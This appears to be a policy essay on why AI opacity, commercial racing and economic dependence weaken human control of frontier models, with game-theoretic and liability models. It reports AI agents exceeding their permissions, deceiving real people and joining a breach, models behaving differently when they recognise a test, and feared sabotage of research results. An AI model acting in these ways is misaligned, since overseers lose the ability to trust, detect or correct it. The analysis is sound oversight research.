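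Making tests more realistic helps for a time, but OpenAI's researchers warn that newer models may easily recognise that a setting is artificial, even if it seemed real to earlier models. Evaluators can instead study records of real use, where there is no test to recognise, but they then find a fault only after the model has acted on it.

### From opacity to weaker control

Opacity weakens control by making it harder for overseers to detect a fault, find its cause, and decide whether a model is fit for release.

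People can stop a system in time only if they notice that something is wrong. They don't always need to understand the model to notice, since unusual data traffic was enough to alert AISI's staff to their runaway test. Detection is much harder when the harmful action resembles ordinary work. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI considers whether a model used for research might alter test results, add weaknesses to software or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. These actions would trigger no alarm, and people might discover the damage only after others had built on the corrupted work.

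To correct a system, developers need to know what caused the fault. An agent that exceeds its permissions may have learned to do so from a badly chosen reward or from its training data, or it may have misread its instructions, and each cause needs a different repair. If developers guess wrong, they may suppress the symptom without fixing the cause. Finding the cause is hard even with full access to the model and its records. Anthropic took a month to conclude that its incidents were an alignment problem as well as an operational one.

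Assurance before release is the hardest of the three, because it concerns situations that have not happened yet. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot test a model in every environment the model might encounter. Even if the tests are perfectly realistic, n independent trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and a model that handles a million tasks a day would then fail 300 times a day. If engineers understood the mechanism behind the behaviour, they could rule out some failures without testing for each one.

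Limits on an AI system's access work even when nobody understands how the model works inside, so opacity matters most where an organisation gives a system broad access and relies on it to behave well.

### Trust without understanding

One objection is that society should be able to manage the risks of opaque AI models if it can manage those of other things people rely on but cannot see into. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and passengers trust pilots without knowing what happens in their brains.

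The comparison is reasonable, but trust in drugs and pilots rests on things that AI models mostly lack. One is that behaviour in testing matches behaviour in use. Aspirin works the same way at home as in a clinical trial, whereas a model may act differently once it recognises a test. People can also behave better when watched, which is one reason airlines record flights as well as testing pilots.

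Long experience can also give people reason to trust something they don't understand. Doctors had given aspirin to millions of patients before they understood how it worked, and the drug had not changed in the meantime. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, and what users learn about one version may not hold for the next. People also trust pilots partly because they have much longer experience with human beings and roughly know their motives and weaknesses.

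The third problem is accountability. A pilot who ignores the rules knows they could lose their licence, income or life, but a model has nothing comparable at stake. The company that built it can be held to account, but only if outsiders find out what happened.

These differences are stronger reasons against releasing new models quickly and giving them broad powers than against using opaque models at all. A hospital that used one version of a model for a single task for years and recorded the outcomes could come to trust it much as doctors came to trust aspirin. The objection also leaves out that drug regulators, who may not know how a molecule works, can require the manufacturer to hand over its trial results, whereas most AI developers decide for themselves what to hand over.

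### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the fullest measure of what AI companies make public. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others can build on, including frontier models. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals the sources of its training data, the computing power it used and how it monitors its model after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, almost back to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

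| Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the latter two companies share no information about the data behind their models, the risks the models pose or the steps they take to reduce those risks.

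Part of the fall may come from the index. The researchers changed many indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, so Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises readers to interpret the drop with care. Companies that filled in their own reports also scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Of the companies in both editions, Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14.

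A low score does not mean that a model is dangerous. Some indicators, such as carbon emissions, have little to do with control, but others matter a great deal. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Companies also tended to publish evaluation results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations.

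A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, an average score of only 30. Scores differ most clearly by type of customer, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses score highest. They earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, labour and computing power behind their models. This may be because business customers are better placed to insist on answers before they sign a contract.

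### Who gets to test a model

Outside evaluators can learn far more than the public if a developer gives them early access, but in the UK that access is voluntary. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not received the model for testing before its release, although similar organisations in the United States had. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider shift towards protectionism among American companies.

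Later that month, Politico offered another explanation, reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partner countries received the models. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of US organisations.

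If the report is right, Anthropic was not solely responsible for the secrecy, and a friendlier relationship with the company would not have been enough to get AISI the model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable systems and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But a government that depends on voluntary access cannot choose which models it misses. Missing Mythos 5.1 was awkward because its predecessor, Mythos 5, had carried out most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's own test.

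Companies can also attach conditions to access that make it less useful. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of the company's models. According to Exame, AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction is a bigger problem if models from the same family share blind spots, because AISI could not use another company's model as a check.

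Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have far more advanced systems than their released ones and are struggling to keep them under control. Some people in the companies and the wider research community have reportedly discussed keeping the most advanced future models for internal use. Outsiders cannot verify these claims, but the Hugging Face breach showed that internal models can cause harm outside a company. Keeping a dangerous model off the market protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also means that outside evaluators miss the point at which they would normally examine it.

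### How late outsiders learn of incidents

Outsiders may learn of an incident late because the company did not notice it or did not tell them. Anthropic made its April breach public within two weeks of finding it, so almost all of the delay came from a failure to look. By contrast, OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were using a message board, but the public heard about it only after the July breach.

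A deadline for reporting incidents would shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but not the delay before a company discovers the incident. To shorten that delay, developers have to review their agents' records regularly, and someone outside the company has to be able to check that they do. The affected organisations may not notice a breach either, so they cannot replace these reviews.

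Delayed disclosure also affects other developers, because several companies may be running similar tests with similar faults. If OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic might not have looked for breaches of its own.

### Companies' reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a model got around a safeguard could help attackers do the same, and anyone who obtained the weights of a model with dangerous abilities could remove its protections. Even AISI, which publishes many of its findings, would have little reason to publish working instructions for an attack.

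Companies also want to protect what they spent money to develop. Rivals can use a model's full chain of thought for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Details of training methods may be even more sensitive. Anthropic's co-founder defended the redactions to METR's assessment as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. This argument is plausible but convenient, since it lets a company present the protection of its lead as a public service. Outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more without seeing what the company withheld.

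Both reasons are much stronger against publication than against confidential access. A government institute can examine a model's weights or read its full reasoning without passing them on to competitors, just as drug regulators handle confidential data. But every additional copy or account is another target for thieves, and the public has to trust the institute's judgement without seeing the evidence. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic have to trust METR in the same way. They would have better grounds for trust if more than one evaluator had seen the same material, or if the evaluator, rather than the company, had made the final decision on what to remove.

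Much of the information overseers need is not sensitive. A hacker or a competitor could make almost no use of the date of an incident, the date the company discovered it, the type of system affected or the number of runs reviewed. The same is true of information about which outside bodies tested a model before its release, for how long, and under what restrictions.

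## When commercial incentives work against control

Many decisions that affect control put a developer at a commercial disadvantage while mostly benefiting outsiders. For example, a developer that publishes the date on which it discovered an incident may lose customers. Commercial incentives can distort such decisions in three ways. A developer bears only part of the harm its models might do, a careful developer risks losing to a careless one, and a developer that has promised large sums to suppliers and investors needs its revenue to keep growing. Each of these can operate without the others, so fixing one may not help much. For instance, making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would not restrain a rival in a country whose courts ignore such claims.

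### Harm too large to pay for

If courts could make a developer pay for all the harm its models did, the developer would weigh precautions much as society would. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why this fails when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court awards. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 in damages like one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

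In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm H. The best level of care for society minimises:

x + p(x)H

A company with assets A can lose no more than A, so if it cares only about its average return, it minimises x + p(x)A instead. When A is smaller than H, the company spends too little on care and may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

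Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society, which therefore gains $800 million from it. But it is worth only $50 million to a firm that can pay at most $50 billion, so the firm is $150 million better off without it.

The gap narrows as developers grow. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public. It raised another $81 billion in November. If it stood to lose all of that, the precaution would be worth roughly $210 million to it, barely more than its cost. At the end of November, the stock market valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. If liability could wipe out that value, the owners would have more at stake than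 the entire harm, and the precaution would be worth the full $1 billion to them. Much of that value rests on future profits, so it would vanish in a catastrophe instead of reaching the victims, but the prospect of losing it can still deter the owners.

All this depends on courts holding the developer liable. Victims would have to show that a particular model caused the harm and that the developer, rather than the customer who deployed it, was responsible. Causation is difficult to prove when nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour. In the worst cases, there might be no working court. Even with a judgment against them, small developers would still be unable to pay the damages, as would almost anyone who downloads a published model and runs it at home.

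The legal rule also affects how much reason a company has to be careful. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose the total risk is 0.3 per cent and a precaution removes a third of it. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves the firm with $50 billion only $50 million in expected liability. Under negligence, it saves the firm $150 million, because the firm also escapes liability for the remaining risk. But a court can apply the negligence rule only if it can say what proper care would have been, and AI developers themselves disagree about that.

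Companies will not voluntarily close the gap by buying insurance. Fully insuring against the $1 trillion accident would cost at least $1 billion for each 0.1 per cent of risk, and most of the premium would pay for losses the company would never have to bear. Shavell concluded that a company interested only in its average return would buy no insurance.

One developer's mistakes can also harm the others. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives every developer a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because its rivals would share the damage from its mistakes.

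### How a race wears down safety

Two firms may both end up careless even though each would prefer a careful industry. In the table below, higher numbers are better for the firm, and only their ranking matters.

| | Firm B keeps its safety measures | Firm B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its safety measures | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A cuts them | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

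If B keeps its safety measures, A does better by cutting its own and reaching the market first (4 instead of 3). If B cuts them, A does better by cutting too (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both cut and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their measures. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising not to cut does not solve it, because each firm gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

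*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first transformative AI. In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

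Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

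s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. If the formula gives a value of 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table below uses these formulas with μ = 1. At that value, a team that has the greatest possible advantage in capability and takes every precaution ties with a rival that takes none.

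| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more rivals usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut safety in that situation and a weak team rarely beats four others.

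Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and two teams that discover they are level will both abandon their precautions. The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this information can raise or lower the risk, because rivals may also discover that they are far apart and compete less hard.

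The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single decisive winner. In reality, a developer that comes second can still earn billions of dollars a year. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The danger therefore depends partly on whether AI companies believe that the first to build a very powerful system will win everything. Companies that believe this will race as the model predicts, even if they are wrong.

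Rivals in real races also differ in caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system too early, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent. This is one argument for fewer developers. Researchers at the University of Chicago reach a similar conclusion in a working paper described by the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris. They find that where a market has few competitors, giving developers more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on safety and capability together.

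### Firms that would stop if their rivals did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce.

If they meant it, one payoff in the table above is wrong. Suppose a firm that cuts safety while the other does not gets 2 instead of 4, because the danger outweighs the extra profit. Each firm will then keep its safety measures if it is sure the other will, and cut them if it is not. This is a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither firm gains by cutting safety when the other keeps it.

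*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the two executives and presents a model in which competition can become a coordination problem of this kind. Two firms earn more as their technology advances, but each advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Whether a firm gains by continuing depends on how the growth in profits compares with the risk of losing them. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 2 per cent but carries a 3 per cent chance of destroying them, a firm does better to stop, provided its rival stops as well.

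If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop at a definite point, no earlier than a monopolist would. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, so both may keep racing until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always make a firm more likely to stop. A firm with quick detection risks little by waiting for its rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Only very fast detection, or a high degree of trust, removes the temptation to wait.

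The model includes only the firms' own profits, not harm to others. Racing could therefore be disastrous even for companies that paid for all the harm they caused, and liability alone would not stop the racing.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people race because they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it increased the risk to the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Unsafe choices depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just on a player's appetite for risk. Volunteers in a game are a poor guide to how company boards behave. But the volunteers bore the risk themselves, and a developer that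 passes much of its risk on to others has less reason to hold back.

### Bills, revenue and investors

A developer that has promised to spend money it has not yet earned would be under pressure even without a close rival. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. An arrangement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, if Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, it would still owe more than $4 billion for those weeks under that arrangement alone.

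Anthropic's revenue is less predictable than its costs because most of its customers pay by usage. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. In 2025 nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). These customers can switch to a rival as soon as it has a better model.

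Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive", that its returns are unclear, and that it draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive staff. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That share is small but hard to judge, because some safety research relies more on people than on computing power.

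Investors have less power over Anthropic than these sums suggest. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them and force a release. In June, the company also still had most of the money it had ever raised. Pressure can instead come through the founders' own plans. Mowshowitz reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. The company's talks with investors before the debut were to cover the effect of a slower pace of new models, according to finanzen.ch's *Warten auf Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Amodei had called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in an essay that Quartz discussed.

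### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. The policy set capability thresholds and the protections required at each. Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more powerful models if it could not put the protections in place first. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

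On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge in the third major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite. It cited a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME magazine more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

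Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, where delay might matter most. Anthropic's caution therefore depends on its lead, as the leading team's does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

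Fudenberg and Koh identify another difficulty. A company that waits for strong evidence of its rivals' caution depends on someone else going first. If every developer adopted the same policy and their leads were small, none would be obliged to go first.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. They conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise nobody would keep, and note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. But they worry that other companies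 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The episode is good evidence for the racing mechanism, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. It is weaker evidence of greed, because Anthropic's argument would be the same if it cared only about safety and believed its rivals were worse. Outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, and the company may not be able to either. But Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose.

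### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face breach suggests that commercial pressure does not always win. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after further incidents with its agents, it paused training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also signalled that OpenAI would hold off on its stock market listing for now because of the safety risks, the Los Angeles Times reported.

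These decisions cost OpenAI money and helped its competitors, but they came after public incidents had already exposed it to bad publicity and official attention. A company has a selfish reason to be careful once it expects its next failure to hurt it too. The pauses are therefore compatible with the theory of externalities, which predicts too little caution about harm that has not yet happened and would fall mainly on others. The shelved release also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November.

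### Anthropic's delay and its share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, or longer if safety work had not progressed enough. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

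Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. That makes it better evidence against the commercial mechanisms than OpenAI's pauses are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It would try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Its policy did not require it to slow down without a commitment from its rivals.

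Sceptics can point out that six weeks is a short delay, that Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and that it had come under public attack over safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its debut. Days earlier, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. The delay may have been partly a response to this pressure. Amodei himself thinks voluntary steps are not enough, since one company that fails to follow safety standards can put the public at risk.

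Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution, but one day's price can't support that, for several reasons:

- Other news arrived at the same time. The shares joined a group of global stock indexes at the close of trading, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy them. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site, traders were also reacting to reports about Anthropic's work on encryption and to speculation about high revenue in November. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions a broader recovery in AI stocks.
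- The price was already swinging widely. Five days earlier it had touched $73.85, and it had recovered by 24 per cent from that low before the announcement.
- Most of the rise came later in the day. The shares opened about 5 per cent up, although Amodei's essay had appeared by mid-morning at the latest.
- A share price reflects expected profits. Even if the delay did push it up, investors may have expected easier treatment from regulators or a more valuable model. They need not have cared about harm to anyone else.

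The next day the shares slipped a little. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another article from the same site, notes that outsiders cannot tell which factor moved them. To find out how investors treat safety delays, researchers would need to study many such delays and subtract the movement of the wider market each time. This case shows only that investors do not punish every delay immediately, since Anthropic's share price did not collapse when the company announced a costly one less than two weeks after its debut.

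### Customers who want controllable products

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that customers want AI they can control. A bank does not want an agent that ignores instructions, and a hospital does not want one that invents test results. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster also requires such models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, the most careful developer should win the most business. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, which is consistent with his claim, although customers may have liked its models for other reasons.

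The objection is right about ordinary faults, because customers notice them, suffer from them and can switch to another supplier. But a customer who has used a model for a year without trouble has learned almost nothing about a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe would also spread the harm among so many people that no single buyer has much reason to pay to prevent it. If the $1 trillion accident fell equally on eight billion people, a precaution worth $1 billion to society would be worth about 12 cents to each of them. A large company would lose more than an average person, but still only a tiny part of the total.

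Some qualities that customers value can make a model harder to control. Persistence is useful in an agent with a difficult job to finish, and OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face to be persistent. Many methods that make models more capable also make their written reasoning less informative to overseers. Customers also have no influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, because they may not know it exists.

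Developers might still build better controls for everyday use that also help in an emergency. A reliable stop button or a complete record of an agent's actions serves both purposes. The market is least likely to supply measures with no everyday use, such as tests for a kind of deception that no customer has encountered.

### Racing without profit

Profit may not be the underlying problem, because governments are also racing to develop AI. finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has rejected a pause in AI development because the United States is competing with China. Amodei made a similar argument against a complete halt on the day he announced his company's delay, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

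The race models do not require a profit motive either. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team only has to prefer its own victory to a rival's. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states that may cut corners on safety to deploy a dangerous technology first. It examines their relative knowledge, how much performance they lose by taking safety measures, and the enmity between them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that such a race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy.

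In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that states must behave this way. They set out a payoff table like the one above, with two states in place of two firms, and argue that it overstates the benefits of racing and leaves out much of the danger. They add that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race too, so racing may leave it worse off even by its own standards. But a government that doubts the danger will still find the original table convincing.

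Public bodies can be careless or secretive even when they have no prospect of profit. The UK's AI Security Institute has no products to sell, yet it gave agents under test an open internet connection, and the agents deceived real people. In 1975 an accident damaged a Soviet reactor near Leningrad of the same design as those later built at Chernobyl. The authorities kept the accident secret, which made it harder for operators at other plants to learn from it. Officials had their careers and the state's prestige to protect, and other people bore the consequences of their silence, much as they do when a company hides a fault.

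The externality therefore arises whenever the people who decide to take a risk stand to gain more than they could lose, whether they gain money, votes or military advantage. But profit still explains much of the current pace of AI development. Private firms develop most of the notable AI models, and their investors and customers pay for the computing power. Without this money, the race would slow down unless governments paid instead.

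Public ownership would remove pressure from investors but could also remove some checks on a developer. A ministry's customers cannot easily leave, courts may have little power over it, and it can classify its mistakes as state secrets. The Chicago researchers find that a government project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. That result depends on the project's purpose, and one founded to beat China would put speed before safety.

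## When dependence makes an AI system too costly to switch off

Whether a company or a government builds an AI system, other people come to organise their work around it. They leave vacancies unfilled, cancel older software and promise customers faster service. Each decision saves money and makes the system a little harder to do without. If officials later suspect that the system is causing harm, they also have to consider the harm that stopping it would cause.

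### Dependence and mere use

An organisation depends on an AI system, or on its supplier, if it cannot perform an important function at an acceptable level without it. Heavy use alone is not dependence. Suppose a hospital that reads 100 scans a day installs an AI system and then reads 130. If it loses the system and goes back to 100, it has lost a benefit of 30 scans a day but is no worse off than before it installed the system. If it has meanwhile let several radiologists go and can read only 60, it ends up 40 scans a day below where it started, and that shortfall measures how far it has come to depend on the system.

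Dependence can also grow without anyone losing a job. If patient numbers rise until the hospital needs 130 scans a day, 100 is no longer enough, even though every radiologist is still there.

To find out how far an organisation depends on a system, one can ask what would happen if the system disappeared for an hour, for a month or for good. The answers can differ a great deal, as in these three invented cases:

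| Function | An hour | A month | For good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertising agency drafts copy with a chatbot | Staff barely notice | Staff write more slowly | The agency buys another chatbot |
| A bank screens card payments for fraud with an AI system | Payments stop or go through unchecked | The bank uses cruder rules and loses more to fraud | The bank installs another system |
| A ministry assesses benefit claims with an AI system and has let its assessors go | A short queue forms | Claimants cannot pay their rent | The ministry spends years rebuilding its staff |

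The bank is most vulnerable to a short interruption, so it needs a standby system that starts at once. The ministry can cope with a lost hour, but a month without the system would be a disaster because it cannot train new assessors in that time.

### Able to stop a system but unwilling

In their safety-engineering study, Barrett and colleagues describe a route to loss of control that begins when people recognise that they should take a system offline or restrict it, and can do so, but are unwilling for any of several reasons. A company may depend on the system economically, for revenue or to keep up with competitors. The dependence may be operational, if a critical service would break down without the system, or political, if powerful people have invested in AI and resist limits that would reduce their returns. Managers who have staked their reputations on a project may also find it hard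 to admit that it has gone wrong.

Dependence based on lost skills takes away people's ability to do the work rather than their willingness to stop the system. Staff who have forgotten how to assess a claim can still switch the system off, but they cannot assess the claims that then pile up.

Political dependence also exists between countries, since a government may rely on a model that another government can withdraw. It then has to worry that the other government will cut off the model, as well as that it will be reluctant to switch the model off itself. Over decades, dependence might also weaken people's influence over their institutions, but within a few years switching off a system can already become too disruptive.

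One system can involve all of these. If the ministry switched the system off, claimants would go unpaid. Its assessors have left, and its minister may have publicly announced the savings. A government can quickly compensate a firm for a week's lost revenue, but it can't train an experienced assessor in a week, however much it spends.

### The probability at which stopping pays

A government that suspects a system has to compare two losses. Let p be the probability that the system will do harm H if it keeps running, and let C be the cost of interrupting it. Stopping pays when:

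pH > C, or p > C/H

Suppose an AI system could cause €100 billion of harm. If switching it off would cost €1 billion, doing so is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 1 per cent. If the economy has come to depend on the system and switching it off would cost €20 billion, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A rational government will then tolerate 20 times the risk, even though the system is no safer.

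Suppose officials put the probability at 15 per cent. A government that can interrupt the system for €1 billion does so, while one that would have to pay €20 billion leaves it running and accepts an expected loss of €15 billion. Both have made the right choice in their circumstances, but the second is €14 billion worse off in expectation.

Part of C is the benefit the system provides while it works. People rightly accept more risk from a cancer drug than from a hay fever tablet, and likewise more risk from more useful software. The rest is disruption that occurs because the alternatives no longer exist. If €5 billion of the €20 billion is lost benefit and €15 billion is disruption, a government that had kept an alternative could stop the system at 5 per cent.

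A higher threshold for switching off a system also requires stronger evidence. Reviewers might soon find enough to put the probability of serious harm above 1 per cent, but they may not be able to show that it exceeds 20 per cent until the harm has begun. Opacity makes this probability harder for officials to estimate, because nobody can fully explain how the system works.

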